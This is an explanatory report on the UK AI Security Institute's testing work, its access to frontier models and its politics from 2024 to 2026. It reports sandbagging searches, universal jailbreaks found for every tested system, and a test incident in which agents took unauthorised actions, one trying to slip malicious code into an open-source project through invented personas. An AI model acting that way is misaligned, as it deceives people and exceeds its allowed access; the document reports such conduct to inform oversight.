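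It also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. An automatic monitor searched more than 2,700 transcripts and found no model reasoning about whether to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. The search could only find intentions that a model wrote down, so it doesn't rule out sandbagging.

Some of the institute's largest studies were about ordinary users. More than 76,000 people took part in its research on political persuasion, which found that larger models were more persuasive. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But when people researched political issues with a chatbot, they learned about as much as people who searched the web, and their belief in misinformation fell by almost the same amount.

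### Finding and fixing weak safeguards

By December 2025 the institute had found a "universal jailbreak" for every system it had tested, meaning a way past the model's safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. Even so, the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours in the time needed to find one is a real improvement. It took an expert team at the institute those seven hours, and a novice would probably have needed far longer.

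But the improvement was uneven. Companies had concentrated on preventing biological misuse, and the same model could be much easier to misuse in other ways. More capable models were not necessarily better protected. In one comparison, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute concluded that protection depended mainly on how much effort a company had put into it.

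Anthropic is the best-documented case of a company using the institute's findings. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2025 the company said government researchers had tried to get around early versions of its safeguards, and that it had changed its defences in response to their findings. The institute had received systems at several stages of development, so it could report some flaws early enough for Anthropic to fix them before release.

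Beaumont reported that tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in the companies' protections against biological misuse. The UK government said the institute was working with companies to strengthen safeguards. Neither Beaumont nor the government published a list matching each flaw to a repair and a release date. A detailed list could help attackers, so some secrecy is necessary, but without one the public cannot judge how many of the vulnerabilities were serious or how many the companies fixed in time.

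The institute still depended on the companies for access to their models, according to the report's appendix. It used the models over the internet, sometimes before release or with different safeguards from the public version, and often could not fine-tune them. Hogarth had told peers in 2023 that being able to fine-tune models was necessary for assessing cyber risk, and the institute acknowledged that without it, its tests might underestimate what models could do.

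### Cyberattacks in 2026

By 2026 the institute was testing whether models could carry out a whole cyberattack. It built practice networks known as cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model had been able to do a year earlier. But it failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial system.

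In May the AI Security Institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so the two models could have been closer in ability than their scores suggest. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

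The ranges were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts the sceptics' argument that people were making too much of Mythos, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and had been released without causing a disaster. That is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but it is much weaker evidence against the institute's conclusion, which was only about weak networks. The institute agreed with the sceptics that the models were close, having found GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos Preview.

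In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even that trend predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was too early to know whether their results marked a new trend or a single jump.

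METR, the non-profit that had helped with the Bletchley demonstrations, found a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months in software engineering. The institute still warned against treating any one result as a precise measure, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute's estimates depended on the token limit. Without one, models would have succeeded so often that it could not have calculated a reliable time.

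### Open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the institute can test one without the company's permission. But it can't help the developer fix copies that people have already downloaded, and users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards.

In December 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Both figures came from outside sources, the four months from a general index of ability and the eight from METR's longer tasks. By July 2026 the institute had measured the gap in cybersecurity itself. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

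The narrowing gap makes early access more valuable. If the institute finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, defenders may have only a few months to prepare before attackers can download something similar. If the institute waited for a similar open model, it could test without permission, but attackers would have the model too.

### How access grew from 2024 to 2026

The institute's first pre-release tests left it unclear whether the companies were keeping their Bletchley promises. In March 2024 the Chancellor announced in the Budget that the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment. The next month, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not given the institute early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that testing before release was a good idea but very hard to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs,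 objected to companies having to satisfy a different government body in every country.

Hogarth responded more positively in the AI Security Institute's May progress report, describing "real engagement" from the leading companies and promising more details. He and Politico could both have been right, since the institute had tested a model, but one test was far less than regular access to the models of all the companies at Bletchley.

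In June Anthropic confirmed that it had given the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute before today’s* called the disclosure "a rare move". The institute tested a nearly finished version and shared its results with its American counterpart.

The post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that this access was probably very shallow, on the grounds that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper and had described its techniques for stopping the model from refusing requests as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down its safety filters or switch them off. The argument is not conclusive, because it relies on what Anthropic did not say. But the concern was reasonable, because a tester with a few days and ordinary access might miss an ability that thousands of users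 would later find.

By 2025, Anthropic was clearly giving the institute deeper access. It shared unfinished safeguards, versions of models that the public could not use, and information about its internal security. In November, the institute published alignment tests of models including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

The British government had meanwhile signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Google DeepMind, each with a commitment to work with the institute. Google DeepMind's agreement, announced in December 2025, also promised shared data and joint research. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to collaborate on testing dangerous abilities and safeguards. A memorandum of understanding is usually a statement of intentions that a court would not enforce.

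### Anthropic withholds a model

In June 2026 the United States temporarily stopped foreign users from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department was worried that people could get around the models' safeguards. Even after the government lifted the ban, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations but still let the institute test the model.

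In that testing, the AI Security Institute put seven models through a total of 122 runs on two cyber ranges. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the companies' cyber safeguards. Ticong reports that in ten of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

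Anthropic acknowledged in August that both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring. The institute also changed its security, and in October it published an investigation into why the model behaved as it did.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to the institute. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. American testers got access. The institute tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in the same week, so not every American company was withholding its models.

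Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to expand access quickly. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) also quotes the Cabinet Office, which replied only that the institute continued to "collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. Officials were more worried in private, according to the Financial Times' sources.

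Anthropic's explanation was incomplete, because the institute had tested Mythos 5 even though that model was also limited to American organisations. The August pause in outside cyber testing is another possible reason, but it would not explain why American testers could proceed. Pressure from the US government seems the most likely explanation, given what emerged about three weeks after the launch.

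The institute could no longer warn Anthropic about a flaw before launch. It also missed Mythos 5.1, a version that was particularly useful to testers. Mythos shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells more widely, but Fable blocks some of the cyber and biology work that approved researchers can do with Mythos. A tester with only Fable might struggle to tell whether the model lacked an ability or Fable was blocking it.

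Anthropic published its own safety results, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company warned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. The British team that had seen Mythos 5 misbehave did not get the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before launch.

### The White House asks for a delay

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

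A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. If a model can find unknown weaknesses in American networks, the government may want to repair them before anyone else learns about them. The official also gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said that the White House had applied the policy to every new frontier model.

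Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

The companies had launched several models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, two days before the report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House had asked for a delay rather than a permanent refusal, but once a model was on sale, even a short delay meant that British testers had missed their chance to influence its release.

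On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the policy, and that American developers could again give the institute models before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, described the decision as a softer approach to international work on AI safety but did not give the administration's reason. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, so the administration may have been growing more willing to support safety measures in general. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

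### Would compulsion work better?

Companies have shared unfinished safeguards with the institute, explained how they worked and discussed what had gone wrong. Parliament could require access to a finished model, but it would find it much harder to compel this kind of help. In July 2026 the institute also described attacking the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own AI, which would be very difficult without the companies' cooperation.

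Beaumont believes that developers keep working with the institute because its tests are rigorous and deal with real risks. He was running the institute when he wrote this, but the companies' behaviour partly supports him, since several expanded their cooperation though they had no duty to. A company under a legal obligation might hand over only what the law specified and have its lawyers discuss anything more. That is a prediction, because Britain has no compulsory scheme to compare with the voluntary one.

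Outsiders can't calculate how often companies agree to voluntary testing. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, with very few known refusals, but it doesn't publish a list of the models it asked for, and its largest report doesn't name the companies whose models it tested. A company that quietly declined would not appear in the figures. In October 2026 the institute was still advertising "priority access to top models" to job applicants, although events the previous month had shown that it could lose this access.

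The known refusal also came when there were strong reasons for another independent examination. Mythos 5.1 was intended for cybersecurity and life sciences, two of the subjects the institute was set up to test, and its predecessor had just behaved dangerously in the institute's own tests. If refusals mainly involve models like this one, a long list of successful tests is less reassuring than it seems.

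Even so, a British law might not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations, so a rule about models released in Britain would not have applied. A broader law could have left Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, with conflicting instructions from the British and American governments. In September the institute needed the US government's agreement as well as Anthropic's, and Parliament cannot compel the US government to agree.

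A legal duty would be more useful against ordinary reluctance. It could guarantee the institute a minimum testing period, access to fine-tuning and a version of the model without the public safeguards. The institute has worked with limited time or access since 2024, and October's reversal left the companies to decide those terms. The White House would now let American developers share their models, but neither government required them to.

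## How did the institute come through changes of government?

The institute survived Labour's election victory in July 2024 and the change of prime minister from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham two years later. Labour had committed to the institute before taking power, and keeping it cost little. By 2026 its tests of AI's hacking abilities had also made it useful to ministers. Labour promised to give the institute a basis in law but has not done so.

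### No Act of Parliament

Sunak's government had created the institute without an Act of Parliament, and DSIT's policy paper on its mission had no legal force. A government usually has to pass another law to abolish a body that has its own Act, and doing so gives opponents time to object. Labour could close the institute without that delay.

The institute was also closely associated with Rishi Sunak. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to his meeting with the three AI executives in Downing Street in May 2023. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, about a job he took after leaving office, calls him the "driving force" behind the summit where he launched the institute. New prime ministers have little reason to protect their predecessors' favourite projects, especially when the predecessor led another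 party.

### Labour's promises

Labour complained that Sunak was doing too little about frontier AI. On the day the institute launched, the party promised to make companies report before they trained models above a certain level of capability, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023). Companies would also have to carry out safety tests with independent oversight. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, promised a statutory code that would require companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

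In its June manifesto, Labour committed to introducing "binding regulation" on the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024). Transformer reported the day after the election that Kyle had also said Labour would put the institute on "a statutory footing".

A government could keep either promise without keeping the other. Binding rules could require companies to hand over models or test results. A statutory footing would protect the institute from closure by a minister, but would not necessarily let it demand anything from a company.

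On 17 July 2024 the new government said in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out ministers' plans for new laws, that it would place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. It did not specify the requirements in the speech or the briefing notes. Nine days later Kyle (2024), in *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, told MPs that the legislation would give the institute a statutory footing and a "permanent remit". He said the legislation would apply to a few developers and create no new rules for people using AI, and promised a consultation "shortly".

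### The delayed bill

In November 2024 Kyle said the government would legislate the following year. He told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary testing agreements were working, but that leading developers needed a legally binding element. According to Tech Monitor, the bill would also make the institute an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run day to day. The next month, Hersey (2024) reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* Kyle's assurance that developers would not face stricter conditions than they had already accepted voluntarily.

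The UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January in response to 50 recommendations from Matt Clifford. The government accepted his advice to keep supporting and expanding the institute, and said it "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body". It gave spring 2025 as the date for this group of commitments. The consultation that Kyle had promised in July still had not begun.

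By February the government had delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported what unnamed sources had told The Guardian. A senior Labour source said there were "no hard proposals" for the legislation. Another said that a bill had been ready before Christmas, but that ministers feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The sources also said ministers were worried about how the new Trump administration would react. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease* linked the delay to other British efforts to stay on good terms with Washington.

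Ministers gave a different reason in public. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", and did not mention the institute. In October a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described its research, repeated the argument about existing regulators and made no commitment.

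That argument does not explain the delay, because someone could accept the 2025 answers in full and still want the bill. Labour had never proposed to use it to regulate most AI systems, and in 2024 Kyle had promised to leave users alone and concentrate on the few companies at the frontier. The unnamed sources give a better explanation, although they disagree about how far the drafting had got. Ministers were still promising legislation two months after Trump's election, so they probably decided to wait around the time he took office.

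Pressure for a law grew again in 2026. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argued that the manifesto pledge had been sensible in 2024 but relied heavily on what AI might do in future, and that systems with those capabilities had since arrived. In October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The next day *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported plans for "tweaks to legislation" and a new way of responding to incidents.

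In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with the industrial revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four factory inspectors. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. This is a good argument for the institute, although the institute, unlike the inspectors, has no Act to enforce.

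In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, including no statutory power to obtain models, no mandatory reporting of incidents and no power to stop a release. More than two years after Kyle's statement, the institute still depended on ministers for its existence.

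### Money and computing

The Conservatives had planned to keep the institute's funding steady until the end of the decade. In January 2025 Labour said only that DSIT would confirm the funding through "upcoming Spending Reviews", in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. The institute therefore had to compete with DSIT's other work for money.

None of these commitments included an annual figure. The first £100 million, if spread over five years as Neil Lawrence told the Lords, averaged £20 million a year. The institute probably costs more than that now. At the advertised salaries, 100 technical staff would cost between £6.5 million and £14.5 million a year before pensions, and they are only about half the workforce. The institute also has to pay for computing power and secure systems. Its Alignment Project, which funds outside alignment research, had awarded over £27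 million to more than 60 teams by June 2026, according to the AI Security Institute, although the money may have come from more than one year's budget.

Labour was much harder on computing. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of projects that the Conservatives had announced but, it said, not funded. About £800 million was for a supercomputer at Edinburgh University, and the other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, the national computing programme to which the institute had been promised priority access.

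The cut did not cancel the machines already under way in Bristol and Cambridge, and within six months the government had partly changed its mind. In its January 2025 response to Clifford, it agreed to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, starting with a new supercomputer that would double the resource's capacity. It also extended the life of Edinburgh's existing machine, Archer2, to November 2026. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million.

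By 2026 the government was also investing far more in British AI companies and hardware than the institute costs. That June, a minister told the House of Lords that this investment came to £1.6 billion, with £500 million for companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

The second change of prime minister looked riskier in some ways than the first. Burnham had made no promises about the institute comparable to Kyle's. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the incoming team did not regard AI as a priority in itself and was trying to fit it into its other plans. Burnham then abolished the department that housed the institute.

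On 22 July 2026 the UK government published a fact sheet on the changes. Responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services would move to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and online safety and telecoms went to the culture department.

Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which brings together Downing Street and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister most directly. The office includes a new AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser, to run the government's overall AI strategy and find ways to use AI for economic growth and better public services. This taskforce is separate from the one Hogarth chaired in 2023.

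The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up of DSIT "a mistake". It argued that dividing the work among three departments would make coordination harder, and noted that the Government Digital Service, which runs the government's websites and online services, had struggled when it was in the Cabinet Office. Coordination could also become harder for the AI institute, because biologists and computing specialists elsewhere in government now answer to other ministers. But the institute is closer to the prime minister and to the officials who coordinate national security. It also gained a more powerful minister, since Burnham gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table.

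### Its new directors

Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026. He had been Sunak's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, and according to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, he led work on setting up the institute and on the Bletchley summit. His earlier career was even more closely tied to the Conservatives. He advised Michael Gove, a Conservative education secretary, and was digital director of Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*).

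Labour had already brought him back into government in March, as a part-time DSIT adviser on AI and investment. Josh Simons, a Labour MP who had recently been a minister, called him "exactly what we need more of".

Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer when de Zoete was appointed. He is a career civil servant who entered government through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds. The UK government's *Nate Burnikell* records that he was head of safety in the original Taskforce and later ran the institute's research teams as a deputy director. Before that, he worked on the government's response to COVID-19 and on the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees. As the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November, and Downing Street published it the next day.

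It is unclear how the government chose them. The institute advertised for a director in June and promised an open competition, and an August appointment would fit that timetable. But neither UKTN's report of the appointments nor de Zoete's official biography mentions a competition. When PublicTechnology asked about his March post, DSIT said only that it had followed the rules, and would not say whether it had advertised the job or considered anyone else.

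The result also differs from the original plan. The institute had advertised for a director who would lead it as an equal with the chief research officer and be responsible for policy, security and operations. By November the second person with the title of director was Burnikell, whose announced job was strategy.

### Answering to Parliament

The institute is part of a government department, so it answers to Parliament mainly through a minister. MPs can also invite its staff to give evidence, but in 2026 one committee struggled to arrange a meeting.

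Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to de Zoete on 7 September to complain that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had heard nothing definite for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute had then offered a date when Parliament would be in recess for the party conferences. Byrne wrote that this was not how public institutions were expected to work with Parliament, and asked for a reply by 15 September.

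The institute had some excuse for the delay, because its department had ceased to exist in July and its director had changed in August. But the committee needed the meeting to finish an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and someone could have explained the delay much earlier.

MPs also had good reason to want answers. On the day Byrne wrote, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about the summer's incidents with AI agents, including one during the institute's own tests. He said that existing good security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them, an embarrassing judgment for an institute that works on AI security. The institute had stopped the tests and was now limiting its agents' internet access and monitoring its tests in real time.

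The break-up of DSIT complicated scrutiny of the institute. Byrne's committee, which took the name of the new business department, examines that department, but the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office. Narayan has a post in both departments, so he can answer for the institute before either one's committee.

The dispute does not seem to have turned the committee against the institute. The committee's November report praised the institute's "invaluable work" and said ministers should protect its access to talent. Other politicians were mostly concerned that the institute had too little power. In September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about Anthropic's decision to withhold a model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

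### Why it survived

Cross-party support best explains why the institute survived the 2024 change of government. Before Labour won, Kyle had promised to strengthen the institute, so closing it would have meant breaking a promise as well as dropping a Conservative project. Labour ministers also kept the people Sunak had chosen, renewing Hogarth's appointment, promoting Ollie Ilott and later hiring de Zoete. However, this support has not faced a severe test, because power has changed parties only once since 2023, and Labour was unusually sympathetic to the institute.

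The institute's low cost helped it survive. Labour kept it in the same summer that it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, although the institute and the projects were both part of the Conservatives' plans for AI. Two years later Burnham dropped plans for a national digital ID programme and used the savings to cut tax on electricity bills, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’*. In both cases, a new government looking for money found far more elsewhere than it would have saved by closing the institute. Low cost can explain why ministers did not close the institute, but not why they let it grow to more than 100 technical staff.

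The institute's technical reputation mattered much more in 2026 than in 2024. When Labour took office, the institute had published one set of results, on five models it did not name. By April 2026 ministers were using its work to warn the public. *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Jarvis, 2026), sent jointly with the technology secretary, cited the institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview about a week after Anthropic announced the model. Later that month Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Ministers' use of the institute's findings is better evidence of its reputation than their praise, because they have an obvious interest in praising their own institute.

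Outside assessments are also favourable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute "highly effective" and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. They also warn that the institute's way of working depends on early access to models. If it lost that access for long, it would be much less useful to ministers.

The institute's usefulness to the security services is harder to judge because much of the evidence would be secret. The head of GCHQ was on the advisory board from the start. In 2025, some months after the institute was renamed, it hired Adam Beaumont from GCHQ as interim director, which Transformer thought would probably strengthen its links with the intelligence agencies. The June 2026 advert listed work with the national security community as one of the director's main duties. But when Beaumont went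 back to GCHQ, the government replaced him with a political adviser and entrepreneur rather than another intelligence official. According to Narayan's September statement, the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, writes the security guidance, and the institute supplies evidence and expertise. The agencies probably value that help, but there is no public evidence that they intervened to save the institute in 2024 or 2026.

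## What did the 2025 renaming change?

The renaming took bias out of the institute's remit and added a team on crime. Most of its other research continued, including studies of how chatbots influence people, and it began funding much more work on keeping AI under human control. Ministers said the new name described the institute's existing work more honestly. They announced it in the same week that Britain sided with the Trump administration at a summit in Paris, and the two decisions were probably connected.

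### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change".

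Kyle's speech covered more than the press release. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and did not decide what counted as bias. He said they also wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, a risk the press release does not mention, and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Britain would share the results with its allies, he said, but could not discuss them publicly.

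The AI Action Summit in Paris had ended three days before the speech. Britain and the United States refused to sign its declaration. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder questions about security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, as Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) recounts. A few weeks before the summit, Trump had rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI safeguards.

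Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its AI model, Claude, could improve public services and help scientists. Another government team, the Sovereign AI unit, was responsible for the agreement. It included no financial terms, and the government hoped to make similar agreements with other companies, according to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025).

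Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee. He said other parts of his department were dealing with bias through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are trustworthy. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

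### The remit before and after

In November 2023, DSIT gave the institute a wide remit that included "both AI safety and security". Its early tests were likely to cover biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy, manipulation and effects on democracy, as well as weapons and loss of control.

Three months later, *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) listed four areas for testing: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. It did not mention bias. That same week, the AI Safety Institute published its experiment on biased careers advice, but said its next societal tests would focus on psychological effects and on what AI leads people to believe. The institute had therefore begun to move away from bias a year before the renaming.

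The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, shows what was left after the change.

| Subject | February 2024 | 2025 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | A testing area | Kept, as part of "dual-use science" |
| Cyberattacks | A testing area | Kept |
| Other crimes | Not on the list | A new area |
| AI acting outside human control | A testing area | Kept, with more work on alignment |
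| Safeguards | A testing area | Kept |
| Influence on people who use AI | Part of societal impacts | Kept, as "human influence" |
| Effects on the economy and infrastructure | Not on the list | A new area, "societal resilience" |
| Bias and discrimination | Not on the list, but the subject of a published study | Not on the list |

Even the work on crime was less new than Kyle's announcement suggested. In October 2024 the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentioned that the societal impacts team was already considering how AI could enable crime. Kyle gave this work its own team and made the Home Office a partner.

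The team's early tests were fairly simple. Working with other parts of government, the AI Security Institute wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling money from an employer without the auditors noticing. It reworded them to make a large set and put them to several models. Another model then marked each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. This measures whether a model will help, but not whether its answer would make a crime easier. The tests also used only single questions in text, although deepfake video and cloned voices were among ministers' worries.

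Recruitment took time as well. In July 2025, five months after Kyle launched the team, the institute was advertising for someone to lead the team's work (UKTN, 2025). It also wanted people to build tests of AI agents and of models that produce images and sound. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* also describes plans to test consumer apps built on these models. Child sexual abuse was prominent in the Munich announcement, but the research agenda three months later describes it only as an "emerging area" the institute was exploring.

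### Persuasion and emotional reliance

Meyer reported that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" and no longer appeared to be working on AI that might run out of control. The article first appeared the day before Kyle's speech. The institute's later work contradicts both claims.

The 2025 agenda includes research on three ways AI could influence people: open persuasion or deception, emotional bonds with chatbots, and manipulation too subtle for users to notice. In one study, people and chatbots played a game in which a detective questioned another player to work out that player's gender. The other player was told either to answer honestly or to lie, so researchers could measure how well a chatbot deceived people and spotted their lies. The AI Security Institute had also surveyed more than a thousand people about chatbots that behave like humans. Most British respondents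 thought AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human.

The institute published its large study of political persuasion in *Science* in December 2025. The same month, the institute reported that nearly 10% of people in Britain used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. Some of this research may have started before the renaming, so its publication alone does not prove that ministers still supported such work. But in April 2026 the institute published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and found that it depended partly on how users phrased their messages.

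The institute broadened its societal research in 2025 by adding work on societal resilience. Its researchers planned to track how dependent people and businesses were becoming on AI, whether interactions between AI agents could destabilise markets, and how automation would affect jobs.

But its research on unequal treatment shrank. The careers experiment had compared the advice a model gave to teenagers from richer and poorer families. The 2025 agenda still includes research on careers advice, but that research is about whether following a chatbot's advice improves or harms people's wellbeing. A model could help its users on average and still give poorer teenagers worse advice.

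### Money for alignment

The institute launched the Alignment Project, its fund for outside alignment research, in August 2025. The fund covered fields well beyond computer science, and on launch day Irving posted a list of questions for cognitive scientists. By February 2026 the institute had chosen the first 60 projects to fund, and new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million.

The alignment funding is the best evidence that the institute did not restrict itself to threats from criminals and hostile states, because an AI system can be dangerously misaligned without anyone misusing it. The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year, more than three times the original average of about £20 million. The alignment funding equals about two fifths of one year's budget, although partners contributed some of it and the grants may run for several years.

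In March 2025 the institute also launched a Challenge Fund for research on preventing the misuse of AI, according to techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade association. Before the renaming, by contrast, the institute had invited grant applications on manipulation of public opinion and on bias in systems used for transport and emergency services.

The institute's own researchers also kept working on loss of control. In April 2026 they published an update on how they test whether a model would sabotage AI safety research.

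### The critics who saw a narrower institute

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected that ministers had explicitly excluded bias from the institute's work. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting the problem could turn the public against AI. In a longer statement published by UKAuthority, he said Britain still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

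Birtwistle was right that the government had abandoned a commitment. In 2023 Sunak had promised that the institute would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers. Kyle answered only part of the objection in his letter. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people developing remedies for bias, but Kyle did not say that anyone else in government would test frontier models for bias before their release.

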